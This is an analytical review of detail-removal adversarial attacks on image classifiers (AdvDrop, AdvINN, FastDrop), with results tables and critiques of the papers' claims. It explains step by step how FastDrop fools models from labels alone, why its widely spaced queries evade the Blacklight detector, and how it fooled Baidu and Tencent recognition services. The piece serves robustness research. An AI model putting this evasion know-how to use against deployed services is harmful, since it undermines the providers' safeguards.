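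Attackers with access to a network's gradients normally have high success rates. In the same paper, PGD also fooled the undefended network every time, changing each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255. FGSM reached 91.90% with the same limit. Among the attacks that measure the size of the disturbance with the $\ell_2$ norm, DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point at which the label changes, reached 99.00%. The C&W attack from "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks", which trades the size of the disturbance against its effect, reached 84.30%. AdvDrop's 100% is evidence that coarsening alone is enough to defeat an undefended ResNet50, but it doesn't make AdvDrop a stronger attack than PGD.

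The attacks differ more in how visibly they damage the image. AdvDrop reached its 100% success rate at the loosest limit, where image files shrank by more than a third. It did better than PGD in an LPIPS comparison that covered PGD under several $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits. Duan and colleagues call this a perception study, though it used LPIPS scores rather than human viewers.

PGD is also a weak baseline for such a comparison. Its steps follow the sign of the gradient, so they push every pixel towards the edge of the permitted range, including pixels in smooth areas, where people notice noise most easily. PGD has no term that favours smaller changes within the limit. A better LPIPS score than PGD's doesn't establish that removing detail is less visible than adding it, because other additive attacks are designed to be less visible. AdvINN's evaluation includes some of them.

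### How AdvINN exchanges detail between two images

AdvINN takes two images as input, the photograph and a second image that represents the wrong class. It passes them through an invertible neural network, in which the two images alter each other, and produces the adversarial image and a residual image that the attacker keeps. Because the network is invertible, anyone with both outputs can calculate the inputs exactly.

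The processing begins with a Haar wavelet transform, which plays the same role as the DCT in AdvDrop. For each 2×2 square of pixels, it computes one number for the overall brightness and three for the differences from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonals. This turns a 224 × 224 colour channel into four 112 × 112 grids, one coarse and three containing fine detail, without losing any information. Chen and colleagues include the transform so that the attack can concentrate its changes in the fine-detail grids, where people are less likely to notice them.

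The two sets of grids then pass through two coupling blocks. Let $a$ stand for the photograph's wavelet numbers and $b$ for those of the second image. Each block computes

$$a_i=a_{i-1}\odot e^{s(\psi(b_{i-1}))}+\phi(b_{i-1})$$

$$b_i=b_{i-1}\odot e^{s(\rho(a_i))}+\eta(a_i)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $\psi$, $\phi$, $\rho$ and $\eta$ are small neural networks, and $s$ keeps the scaling within bounds. In words, the second image determines how to rescale and shift the photograph, and the altered photograph then determines how to rescale and shift the second image.

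The block is easy to reverse, even though none of the four small networks needs to be reversible:

$$b_{i-1}=\big(b_i-\eta(a_i)\big)\odot e^{-s(\rho(a_i))}$$

$$a_{i-1}=\big(a_i-\phi(b_{i-1})\big)\odot e^{-s(\psi(b_{i-1}))}$$

With both outputs, one can feed $a_i$ to $\eta$ and $\rho$, undo the second change to recover $b_{i-1}$, and then undo the first in the same way. After the last block, an inverse wavelet transform turns both sets of grids back into images. AdvINN rounds the adversarial image to whole pixel values from 0 to 255, so reversing the process from the finished file is slightly inexact.

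A classifier's owner receives only the adversarial image. Without the residual, the owner can't reverse the calculation, and so can't recover the photograph's lost detail any more than after an ordinary removal attack.

### Does the exchange conserve anything?

Chen and colleagues summarise the exchange in two lines:

$$x_{adv}=x-\sigma+\delta,\qquad x_r=x_{tgt}+\sigma-\delta$$

In the second line, the residual, $x_r$, equals the second image, $x_{tgt}$, plus what the photograph lost and minus what it gained. The paper derives this from the network being invertible and so preserving information.

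Adding the two lines gives $x_{adv}+x_r=x+x_{tgt}$, so the outputs would have to sum to the inputs. An invertible network doesn't guarantee that. For example, without the scaling, if the photograph has a wavelet number of 10 and the second image has 4, then $\phi(4)=-3$ changes the photograph's number to 7, and $\eta(7)=1$ changes the second image's number to 5. Both steps can be undone exactly, but the total falls from 14 to 12 because the photograph loses 3 and the second image gains only 1.

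Preserving information in this sense means only that different pairs of inputs always give different pairs of outputs. It doesn't mean that detail moves from one image to the other. A coupling block could even perform an ordinary additive attack, by setting the scaling to 1 and letting $\phi$ produce a disturbance. The claim that AdvINN removes and adds detail at the same time must therefore be judged by how the finished images look.

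Chen and colleagues attacked a photograph of a goldfinch so that the classifier would label it "face powder". To estimate the detail that the attack dropped, they replaced the second image with a uniform one and ran the same exchange network again. They reason that a uniform image has no features to contribute, so whatever appears in the residual must have come from the bird. The dropped detail corresponded to the goldfinch's head, chest and tail with one kind of second image, and was a faint trace of the bird's outline with another.

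The pictures make it plausible that AdvINN weakens features of the original class, but they can't cleanly separate removal from addition. The attack has already tuned the exchange network against the classifier, so the network's weights can carry information about the wrong class. With two coupling blocks, those weights can add patterns to the photograph even when the second image is blank.

### Choosing the second image and training the exchange

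AdvINN searches over the weights of the exchange network, and it repeats the search for the images it attacks. It minimises

$$L=\lambda\,L_{adv}(x_{adv},t)+L_{rec}(x_{adv},x)$$

The first term is the classifier's loss for the chosen wrong label $t$. The second term penalises visible change, which AdvDrop's loss doesn't do. It sums the squared differences in the four wavelet grids, giving the coarse grid twice the weight of each of the others, and adds a small penalty for differences in the internal activations of VGG-16, an older image classifier. LPIPS also compares network activations, so a good LPIPS score for AdvINN is partly a result of this penalty.

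Chen and colleagues tried three sources for the second image:

- The photograph that the classifier assigns to the wrong class with the highest confidence. It works, but a natural photograph also contains background and other irrelevant detail, which slows the search.
- A universal adversarial perturbation, which is a single pattern that pushes many different photographs towards the same class. This made the search about 20% faster.
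- A learned image, which starts as uniform grey and changes according to the classifier's gradient. It needed only about a tenth as many iterations as the universal pattern, and it produced the closest match to the original on ImageNet.

The best-performing version thus generates the second image from scratch instead of starting with a photograph. It does this with the classifier's gradients, much as an additive attack uses them to create its disturbance, and the exchange network controls how the image is blended in.

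With the learned image, the search took 321 iterations on average. When the researchers removed the exchange network and combined the photograph directly with the learned image, LPIPS rose from 0.0118 to 0.0325. The search shortened slightly, to 272 iterations, which contradicts their statement that the exchange speeds up convergence. With an ordinary convolutional network in place of the exchange, LPIPS was 0.0360 and the search took 1,800 iterations. They conclude that preserving information is essential to AdvINN's success. The results show that their network mixes images better than the alternatives, but they don't establish that invertibility is the reason, because an ordinary convolutional network differs from theirs in other ways too.

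The pixel limit had little effect. Raising it from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the largest change only from 0.0281 to 0.0332, roughly half of what the looser limit allows. AdvINN succeeded on every image at limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. It also succeeded every time against two other classifiers, DenseNet121 and Inception_v3, though the researchers more than tripled the weight $\lambda$ for Inception_v3, and the images were somewhat more distorted.

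### An outside measurement of AdvDrop

Chen and colleagues ran AdvDrop themselves on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, again with a ResNet50 as the attacked network. Every attack except SSAH, which mostly changes high frequencies, had to produce the label to which the network gave the lowest probability for the photograph. This requirement rules out easy confusions between similar classes.

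The comparison also included PerC-AL, which minimises a measure of colour difference based on human vision. The results below include SSIM, which is 1 for a perfect match, and FID, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike.

| Attack | Largest pixel change | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.04 | 0.881 | 0.2155 | 35.0 | 90.2% |
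| AdvDrop | 0.07 | 0.977 | 0.0639 | 9.7 | 100.0% |
| C&W | 0.07 | 0.977 | 0.0617 | 11.5 | 91.7% |
| SSAH | 0.03 | 0.991 | 0.0352 | 5.2 | 99.8% |
| PerC-AL | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.0339 | 5.1 | 100.0% |
| AdvINN, learned image | 0.03 | 0.996 | 0.0118 | 1.6 | 100.0% |

AdvDrop's LPIPS is less than a third of PGD's, which agrees with the original paper's comparison of the two. AdvDrop has no overall advantage over C&W, an additive attack that penalises large disturbances. Its SSIM is equal, its LPIPS marginally worse and its FID a little better. PerC-AL reached the same 100% success with about half AdvDrop's LPIPS. On these photographs, AdvDrop is roughly as inconspicuous as an ordinary additive attack designed to limit disturbance, and more conspicuous than the best ones.

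Part of the reason may be AdvDrop's loss, which has no term for visible damage. C&W, PerC-AL and AdvINN all penalise some kind of difference from the original. A version of AdvDrop with a similar penalty might do better, so the table doesn't show whether removal or addition works better in general.

The table's caption gives a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, on pixel changes for all the attacks. AdvDrop exceeded it, with a largest change of 0.07, or about 18 brightness levels. AdvDrop has no setting for a pixel limit, and 8/255 would be meaningless as a limit on its quantization steps, which are whole numbers. C&W and PerC-AL also exceeded the limit, and PGD was slightly over it at 0.04.

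### Visible damage on small images

The same paper tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32 × 32 colour photographs with ten and a hundred classes. The attacked networks were versions of ResNet-20, a smaller relative of ResNet50. Chen and colleagues found that AdvDrop's images deteriorated badly:

| Images | Largest pixel change | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
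| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.977 | 0.0639 | 9.7 | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.774 | 0.2549 | 14.7 | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.46 | 0.570 | 0.4483 | 123.0 | 97.7% |

A change of 0.46 is 117 brightness levels out of 255, enough to turn a mid-grey pixel almost black. The ranking against PGD also reverses, with AdvDrop's LPIPS about five times as high as PGD's on CIFAR-10 (where PGD's was 0.0861) and about three times as high on CIFAR-100.

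The damage extends beyond a few pixels. Chen and colleagues say their $\ell_2$ column measures average energy, and its figures make sense as squared distances. On that reading, PGD changed pixel values by a root-mean-square of 5.3 levels on ImageNet and 5.8 on CIFAR-10, as expected from a limit of 8 levels on both. AdvDrop changed them by 2.8 levels on ImageNet and 38 on CIFAR-10.

A typical change of 38 levels is easy to see. The researchers didn't ask anyone to identify what these images show, so the 97.7% success rate may include pictures that a person would also get wrong.

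One likely cause is the size of the blocks relative to the picture. An 8 × 8 block covers a tiny patch of a 224 × 224 photograph, perhaps a few of a bird's feathers. In a 32 × 32 photograph it covers a quarter of the width and can contain the bird's whole head. The waves within that block then describe the shape of the head more than fine texture, so coarsening them damages what a person needs to recognise the bird.

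Small images can still be attacked without obvious changes. SSAH had an LPIPS of 0.0180 on CIFAR-10, and the three versions of AdvINN had between 0.0030 and 0.0033. The problem is therefore AdvDrop or the settings it was run with.

AdvDrop's settings are somewhat suspect. Rounding can change a block's pixels by a root-mean-square amount of at most half the largest step, so a change of 38 levels would take steps of about 77. (Smaller steps could be enough if AdvDrop first converts the image to JPEG's brightness and colour channels, but steps of 20 still couldn't.) The attack must therefore have run with a loose limit on the pictures least able to tolerate one. Chen and colleagues adjusted AdvINN for the small images by changing the number of coupling blocks, the number of wavelet layers and the weight $\lambda$, but they describe no such adjustment for AdvDrop.

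AdvDrop's results also differ between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in ways that picture size can't explain, since both contain the same kind of photograph at the same resolution. Its FID was more than eight times as high on CIFAR-10, but its largest pixel change was higher on CIFAR-100. Duan and colleagues tested only ImageNet, so they have no CIFAR results to compare with these. Testing several limits on the quantisation table would show whether AdvDrop can stay inconspicuous on small images at a lower success rate.

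These results also make the criticism that AdvDrop is weak at targeted attacks more plausible. The ImageNet test did not support this criticism, but on both CIFAR datasets AdvDrop had the lowest success rate of all the attacks compared, even though it damaged the images far more than any other.

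## Experiments that see only the predicted label

An attacker who sees only labels has no access to gradients and so cannot use AdvDrop or AdvINN. FastDrop, by Mou and colleagues, needs only labels. They had commercial image-recognition services in mind, where every query costs money and a long series of similar queries can reveal the attacker. They therefore assume that the attacker can make few queries, for example 100 per photograph. The attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, and Mou and colleagues leave targeted attacks to later work.

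### Deleting rings and putting them back

AdvDrop transforms a picture block by block, whereas FastDrop takes the Fourier transform of the whole picture at once. For a colour channel of $N\times N$ pixels, the transform is

$$X(u,v)=\sum_{m,n}x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i(um+vn)/N}=A(u,v)\,e^{i\varphi(u,v)}$$

Each coefficient is a complex number with two parts. The amplitude $A$ says how strong a wave pattern is, and the phase $\varphi$ says where its crests fall. The attack then runs as follows:

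1. Divide the grid of amplitudes into square rings one entry wide, which gives 112 rings for a 224 × 224 image.
2. Average the amplitudes in each ring and sort the rings from weakest to strongest.
3. Set the weakest remaining ring to zero, turn the result back into an image and submit it. Repeat until the label changes.
4. Restore the deleted rings one at a time, starting with the last one deleted. If the label is still wrong, keep the ring. If the correct label returns, delete the ring again.
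5. Go through the rings that are still missing once more.

The attack runs steps 4 and 5 only when deletion has changed the image by more than a preset amount.

The rings only roughly separate coarse patterns from fine ones. Mou and colleagues place the low frequencies in the outer rings, so the flat pattern, which sets the average brightness, must sit in a corner of the grid. The outermost ring follows the grid's edges, so it holds the flat pattern but also every wave that varies only from left to right, down to the finest stripes. The waves at the centre are fine in both directions, so deleting from the centre outwards removes fine diagonal texture first and leaves sharp horizontal and vertical edges until late.

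The ten innermost rings are also small, with only 400 of the 50,176 entries between them (less than 1%), so deleting one hardly alters the picture. FastDrop saves queries by deleting several rings at a time in the early stage.

### What happens to the phase

Mou and colleagues preferred the Fourier transform to the DCT and wavelets because it separates amplitude from phase. They argue that changing only the amplitudes leaves the image's structure intact.

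A deleted coefficient can't keep its phase, because $0\cdot e^{i\varphi}=0$ whatever $\varphi$ is. The program may keep the old phase in memory, but the inverse transform multiplies it by zero. Suppose two photographs differ only in a pattern of stripes, which sits a quarter of a wave further to the right in the second. The stripes have the same amplitude in both photographs but different phases. Once FastDrop deletes the stripes' frequency, the two images are identical.

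Deleting some coefficients leaves the others unchanged in both the Fourier transform and the DCT, so keeping the phases of the surviving coefficients is not an advantage of the Fourier transform. A more likely advantage is that it covers the whole image, so deleting coefficients creates no block edges.

The argument does apply to an attack that weakens waves without deleting them. Mou and colleagues tried this by multiplying the amplitudes in the chosen rings by a number from 0.1 to 0.5. This kept every phase, but the attack needed more queries and succeeded less often than when it deleted the waves. With random multipliers, it took about 114 queries and succeeded on 68.5% of images. These tests didn't measure how well viewers could still recognise the pictures, but they provide no evidence that keeping the phase helps the attack.

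What keeps the picture recognisable is the order of deletion. For one colour channel, the distortion depends only on the amplitudes that FastDrop removes:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{\text{deleted}}A(u,v)^2$$

Weak rings contribute little to this sum, so the strong, mostly coarse patterns stay in place while the attack works through the weak ones.

### A search along a single line

FastDrop needs few queries because it ignores almost all of the $2^{112}$ ways to keep or delete the rings. It sorts the rings, which leaves a list of at most 112 images to consider, each missing a little more than the one before. The attacker can compute the whole list from the photograph alone, and needs the model only to find where on the list the label changes.

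If the label changed exactly once along the list, an attacker could find the change by binary search in about seven queries. FastDrop's deletion stage averages 10.9 queries on ImageNet, which is not far above that.

HSJA (HopSkipJumpAttack) has a much harder task. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original photograph. It chooses each direction by submitting many slightly different images and using their labels to estimate which way the boundary between the classes runs. With 150,528 pixel values to adjust, a single label provides very little information about the boundary. GeoDA, another attack that estimates gradients, has the same problem, although its GeoDA-S version needs fewer queries because it searches a smaller subspace.

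FastDrop is fast because it tries only one deletion path. Another combination of rings, or a small additive disturbance, might fool the model with much less change. The restoration stage searches for better combinations, but only near the point where deletion stopped.

### Query counts on ImageNet

Mou and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 photographs, with ResNet50 as the attacked model. They tuned HSJA and GeoDA to reach about the same median $\ell_2$ distortion as FastDrop. BOA, an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, ran with a limit of 1,000 queries:

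| Attack | Success | Median $\ell_2$ | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastDrop | 100.0% | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| GeoDA-S | 100.0% | 15.0 | 453.3 |
| HSJA | 100.0% | 15.1 | 1,245.0 |
| GeoDA-F, full space | 100.0% | 15.3 | 1,817.7 |
| BOA | 67.4% | 20.0 | 359.8 |

FastDrop needed about 1/33 as many queries as GeoDA-S and about 1/90 as many as HSJA. It took 0.9 seconds per image, compared with 207 seconds for BOA on the same graphics card. Against an adversarially trained ResNet50, the number of queries FastDrop needed rose only to 43.4, though the distortion was larger.

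The paper's headline figure of 13 to 133 times fewer queries is for ImageNet, and the advantage was smaller on other datasets. On STL-10, a ten-class collection of photographs, FastDrop needed 20.6 queries against a ResNet18, while GeoDA-S needed 179.8, about nine times as many. On CIFAR-10, FastDrop needed 16.0 queries and its closest rival, GeoDA-F, needed 87.2, but FastDrop succeeded on only 97.5% of the images.

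Matching the distortion at 15 also favours FastDrop, because it stops there, whereas HSJA keeps reducing the distortion as it makes more queries. Mou and colleagues found that further restoration passes didn't help FastDrop. A binary search between the original and the attacked image, using nine extra queries, lowered the median distortion only from 15.0 to 13.4.

FastDrop has no upper limit on distortion, so its 100% success rate means little without the amount it had to remove.

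### How large a distortion of 15 is

The paper doesn't state its pixel scale, which determines how visible an $\ell_2$ distance of 15 is. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, that distance is a root-mean-square change of $15/\sqrt{150528}\approx0.039$ per value. This is about 10 brightness levels out of 255 if pixels run from 0 to 1, but only a twenty-fifth of one level, too small to see, if they run from 0 to 255.

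One of the paper's tests points to the first reading, the 0-to-1 scale. Deleting the strongest rings first gave a median distortion of 164.6. The strongest ring includes the average brightness, so losing it should darken the whole picture greatly. On the 0-to-1 scale, 164.6 is a root-mean-square change of 108 levels, which is about what removing the average brightness of a mid-toned photograph would cause, whereas on the 0-to-255 scale it would be less than half a level.

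The median FastDrop image therefore differs from its original by about 10 levels. In the AdvINN paper's comparison, the averages for AdvDrop and PGD were 2.8 and 5.3 levels. Those attacks had access to the model's gradients and ran on different photographs, so the comparison isn't on equal terms, but it shows how much more distortion came with working without gradients.

FastDrop also allows much larger changes. On ImageNet it restores information only if the distortion exceeds 44, or about 29 levels. Mou and colleagues show randomly chosen examples that look similar to the originals, but they report neither LPIPS nor human judgments. Since $\ell_2$ tends to understate lost detail, HSJA and FastDrop images with the same $\ell_2$ distortion may not look equally altered.

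### What the order and the restoration contribute

The order of deletion makes an enormous difference on ImageNet:

| Order | Average queries | Median $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest ring first (the default) | 13.7 | 14.9 |
| From the centre outwards | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| Strongest ring first | 63.4 | 164.6 |
| From the edge inwards | 63.4 | 164.6 |

The top two rows show that sorting the rings by their strength in each photograph is almost no better than using one fixed order for every photograph. An attack with a fixed order is a filter that gets stronger until the label changes. It uses no information about the model or the particular image except the point at which the label changes.

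It is hard to say how much of FastDrop's success comes from a weakness that only an attacker would find, because any classifier makes more mistakes as pictures lose detail. Mou and colleagues don't report how often an ordinary blur, or JPEG compression with the same $\ell_2$ distortion, changes the label of an unattacked photograph. If ordinary blur changed labels nearly as often as FastDrop does, the attack would mainly be an efficient way to find how much detail each image can lose before its label changes, which would still be useful to an attacker.

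Restoration affects the attack on ImageNet less than its place in the algorithm suggests. Without it, the attack succeeded on 98.4% of images with an average of 10.9 queries, and including it adds fewer than three queries on average. Among the images that went through restoration, two passes left distortions 38% smaller on average than one pass did.

Restoration matters much more on STL-10 with the VGG16 model, where it raised the success rate from 85.8% to 100% and the average number of queries from 4.7 to 13.1. Mou and colleagues attribute the extra successes to unexplained dependencies among the rings. If restoring a ring can cause an error that deleting everything didn't, a model's chance of error doesn't rise steadily as detail disappears.

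Without restoration, the attack failed on 16 of the 1,000 ImageNet photographs, more than expected. Deleting every ring leaves a blank image, so the attack should fail only on photographs that already had the blank image's label. The researchers drew the photographs evenly from the thousand classes, so there should be about one such photograph. Perhaps the program stops before the last rings, though the description of the algorithm doesn't mention this.

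### Blacklight looks for repeated pictures

A defender who can't tell an attacked image from a natural one may still notice someone submitting almost the same image repeatedly. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to detect attacks. It compares each image with all the recent ones, regardless of which account sent them, because an attacker can easily open new accounts.

Comparing a new image with a million stored ones pixel by pixel took 23 minutes, so Blacklight compares short fingerprints. It rounds the pixel values coarsely and writes them out as one long row. It then slides a window along the row and, at each position, computes a hash, a number that changes completely if any value in the window changes. It keeps 50 of these hashes, chosen by numerical order, as the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match those of an earlier image, Blacklight flags the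 new image and refuses to classify it. A secret random value used in computing the hashes stops attackers from working out which pixels to alter.

With these settings, Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. Li and colleagues tested it on ImageNet against eight attacks, which did not include FastDrop. It detected all eight, taking an average of seven queries to detect HSJA. None of the attacks could finish, even when the attacker kept sending queries after rejections.

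Mou and colleagues then ran FastDrop and its rivals against Blacklight, counting the share of attacks that it detected before they were complete:

| Photographs and model | HSJA | GeoDA-S | BOA | FastDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 50.8% | 4.0% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet34 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 62.8% | 1.6% |
| STL-10, VGG16 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 40.2% | 14.9% |

### Why Blacklight missed FastDrop

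Blacklight usually caught HSJA on ImageNet after seven queries, and it caught some other attacks after two, so 13.7 queries can be enough for it to detect an attack.

An earlier version of *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) includes a more direct test, which kept only ten evenly spaced queries from each attack. Blacklight still detected 91% of the HSJA attacks, but only 48% of those using the Boundary Attack, an older method related to HSJA. The paper also simulates an attacker who sees only the model's answers but can somehow work out the exact gradient from them and so run PGD. On CIFAR-10, these attacks took 3.1 queries on average, and Blacklight detected 81% of them. A low query count can therefore help an attacker, but it can't explain a detection rate of 4%.

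The total distortion doesn't explain it either, because FastDrop's median change on ImageNet is 0.039 in Li and colleagues' units, below the limit of 0.05 they set for attacks in their main tests.

The spacing between queries is a better explanation. Blacklight's 2020 settings round pixel values in steps of 50 levels and use windows of 50 values for ImageNet. A change of $d$ levels moves a value across a rounding boundary with a probability of roughly $d/50$, so the chance that a whole window stays the same is about

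$$\left(1-\frac{d}{50}\right)^{50}$$

The expected share of the fingerprint that matches is 61% for a change of half a level, 36% for one level and 5% for three levels. More than half has to match, so Blacklight should recognise a pair of images only if they typically differ by less than about 0.7 of a level.

HSJA soon produces such a pair because it begins with a binary search between two photographs, which halves the distance between successive queries at each step. If the photographs are 100 levels apart, the seventh query differs from the sixth by only 0.8 of a level, which is consistent with the average of seven queries to detection.

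FastDrop takes longer strides. Each deletion removes different waves, so the squares of the separate changes add up. A total change of 10 levels in 11 equal steps means about 3 levels per step, too much for most windows to survive. (Real steps are unequal, and smooth regions change less than textured ones, so this is only a rough estimate.)

Restoration should be easier to detect, because returning one weak ring barely changes the image. Consistent with this, Blacklight's detection rate is higher where restoration adds more queries. The rate is 1.6% for ResNet34 on Flowers-102, where restoration adds 1.8 queries on average, 4.0% for ResNet50 on ImageNet (2.8 queries) and 14.9% for VGG16 on STL-10 (8.4 queries). Three cases prove little, so a more direct test would be to measure detection rates for FastDrop with restoration switched off.

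The optional halving search should be even riskier. If it started from a distance of 10 levels, its fourth query would differ from its third by about 0.6 of a level. Mou and colleagues report no detection rate for the version with the search, so the 4.0% shouldn't be paired with that version's lower distortion of 13.4.

Removing information thus helps FastDrop evade Blacklight only indirectly, by giving the attacker a promising path in advance. The attacker then doesn't need the closely spaced queries used to estimate a gradient. An additive attack that followed a fixed path in steps as large as FastDrop's should also evade Blacklight. BOA may be a partial example, since Blacklight missed about half of BOA's attacks on ImageNet even though BOA used many more queries than FastDrop.

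A defender could accept looser matches. When Li and colleagues lowered the threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15, they caught more of the attacks with large distortions, but false alarms on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.74%. A defender could also use a perceptual hash, which ignores fine detail and should therefore recognise FastDrop's queries as versions of one picture. But the one Li and colleagues tried wrongly flagged over 10% of a set of ordinary photographs from Flickr and 67% of a set of video frames. These papers contain no results for either change against FastDrop.

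### Baidu and Tencent in 2022

Mou and colleagues also attacked two commercial services, Baidu's general object and scene recognition and Tencent's image labelling, using only the top label that each returned:

| Photographs | Baidu queries | Baidu median $\ell_2$ | Tencent queries | Tencent median $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5.1 | 8.6 | 18.5 | 12.2 |
| Flowers-102 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 15.7 | 20.1 |
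| STL-10 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

The success rate was 99.9% or 100% in every case, and an attack took about seven seconds. For the same distortion, HSJA needed 77 times as many queries on average and GeoDA-S 62 times as many, and their attacks took about 6 and 12 minutes respectively.

Baidu's service took fewer queries and less distortion to fool than the undefended ResNet50, possibly in part because of its labels. A general recognition service can have several suitable labels for one photograph, such as "dog", "pet" and the name of the breed. If two of them have nearly equal scores, a slight loss of detail could change which one ranks first, and the new label would still be correct. The researchers define success as an incorrect label, but they don't explain how they judged the labels that these services returned.

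The results apply to the two services as they were in 2022. They show that an outsider could change a commercial system's top label with a handful of queries, but not how either company's current models would respond or how well the attack would work against a multimodal model that answers in sentences.

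## Measurements of the image detail that networks rely on

A removal attack can work only if the network relies on detail whose absence people hardly notice. Training encourages this reliance because using any pattern that helps predict the label lowers the loss, whether or not people can see the pattern.

### Predictive patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

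$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over photographs and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make to $x$.

To test whether ordinary photographs contain useful features that aren't robust, the researchers assigned each CIFAR-10 class the label of another class. They ran a targeted additive attack on every training photograph until a standard network gave it that label, and then trained a new network on the altered photographs with the wrong labels. To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. A network that learned only what people see would get almost every test photograph wrong, and guessing would get 10% right. The new network got 43.7% of unaltered test photographs right, so it must have learned from the faint patterns that the attack added, and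 similar patterns must occur in real photographs of those classes. When the researchers picked the wrong labels at random instead, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training.

Duan and colleagues started from this finding in AdvDrop and asked whether an attacker could remove such features instead of adding them. The definition of robustness allows for this, since $\Delta(x)$ can also contain removals. Suppose $f$ depends on a single frequency coefficient of size 1, which favours the right class in 60% of photographs and the wrong class in the other 40%. Its average agreement with the label is 0.2, so it is useful. An additive attacker with a large enough limit could reverse the coefficient's sign, but rounding can't, because it never moves a coefficient past zero. A removal attacker can instead delete the coefficient from the 60% of photographs where it helps and leave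 it in the 40% where it misleads, which lowers the average to −0.4. Deletion can therefore make a useful feature harmful if the feature sometimes favours the wrong class.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute how meaningful these fragile features are. They built images containing little else and trained several kinds of model on them. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, an ordinary classifier kept 64.5% of the accuracy it reached with natural images. For the internal features of a diffusion model, which learns without labels, the figure was only 14.1%. The researchers conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. Classifiers trained with labels still use these shortcuts, so an attacker can exploit them.

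### How much accuracy fine detail adds

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for such features in the high frequencies. They used the Fourier transform to split each photograph into a low-frequency part, containing the frequencies within a radius $r$ of zero, and a high-frequency part containing the rest. They show eight CIFAR-10 photographs, selected to illustrate the point. A ResNet18 labelled each one correctly from the high-frequency part, which people can barely make out, but wrongly from the low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original. The low-frequency images are therefore adversarial examples made by deletion alone, without any search.

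Their more systematic test trained networks on one part only and tested them on complete photographs:

| Radius $r$ | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

A network trained on complete photographs reached 85.6% accuracy, so adding the frequencies beyond radius 16 raised accuracy by about 8 points. A network trained on only the high frequencies did hardly better than guessing. That result is hard to interpret, because the network was trained only on faint fine detail but tested on ordinary pictures, which look very different.

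### Missing information and unfamiliar pictures

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, dealt with this mismatch by filtering the training photographs too. They compared an ordinary MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network, with copies retrained on filtered ImageNet photographs. Frequencies run from 0 to 159, and the first row keeps almost all of them:

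| Frequencies kept | Ordinary network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 145 | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| 0 to 65 | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 4.6% | 52.0% |
| 30 to 45 | 0.3% | 59.8% |
| 105 to 120 | 0.1% | 52.8% |

With only frequencies up to 10, the ordinary network loses 68.6 points of accuracy, and retraining recovers 47.4 of them. Most of the loss therefore comes from a lack of training on filtered images rather than from missing information. Networks can also classify images from narrow bands of fine detail far more accurately than Wang and colleagues' test suggested, although ImageNet photographs are larger and contain more fine detail than CIFAR-10's. Likewise, a network that fails after a removal attack may still have enough information to classify the image correctly, but not have been trained to use it in that form.

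Coarse and fine detail can also lead a network to different labels. When the researchers kept only low frequencies, the network gave photographs from several similar spider classes the same label. As they restored finer detail, the labels gradually became correct. For some other classes, adding fine detail lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they ran an object detector on 5,000 photographs. In 1,684 of them, the detector recognised some object better after they deleted the high frequencies, although a person could see no reason for the improvement. Fine detail can evidently mislead a network as well as help it.

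It is less clear which frequencies an attack should target. For additive attacks on convolutional networks, *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that the networks were almost as accurate on attacked images as on natural ones when both contained only low frequencies. The difference grew as higher frequencies were restored. However, Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that attacks on low frequencies disturbed the network's use of every frequency band. In *Frame the adversary* (2026), Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues still consider it an open question whether attacks should rely on particular frequencies.

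### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Duan and colleagues attacked only ResNet50s, which are convolutional networks and slide small filters across the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention to update each patch with a weighted average of information from all of them. Averaging has a smoothing effect, and *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that self-attention increasingly weakens high frequencies with depth. Convolutional networks appear to do the opposite. Bu, Huang and Cui measured the high-frequency content inside a ResNet18 in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* and found that it builds up through the layers.

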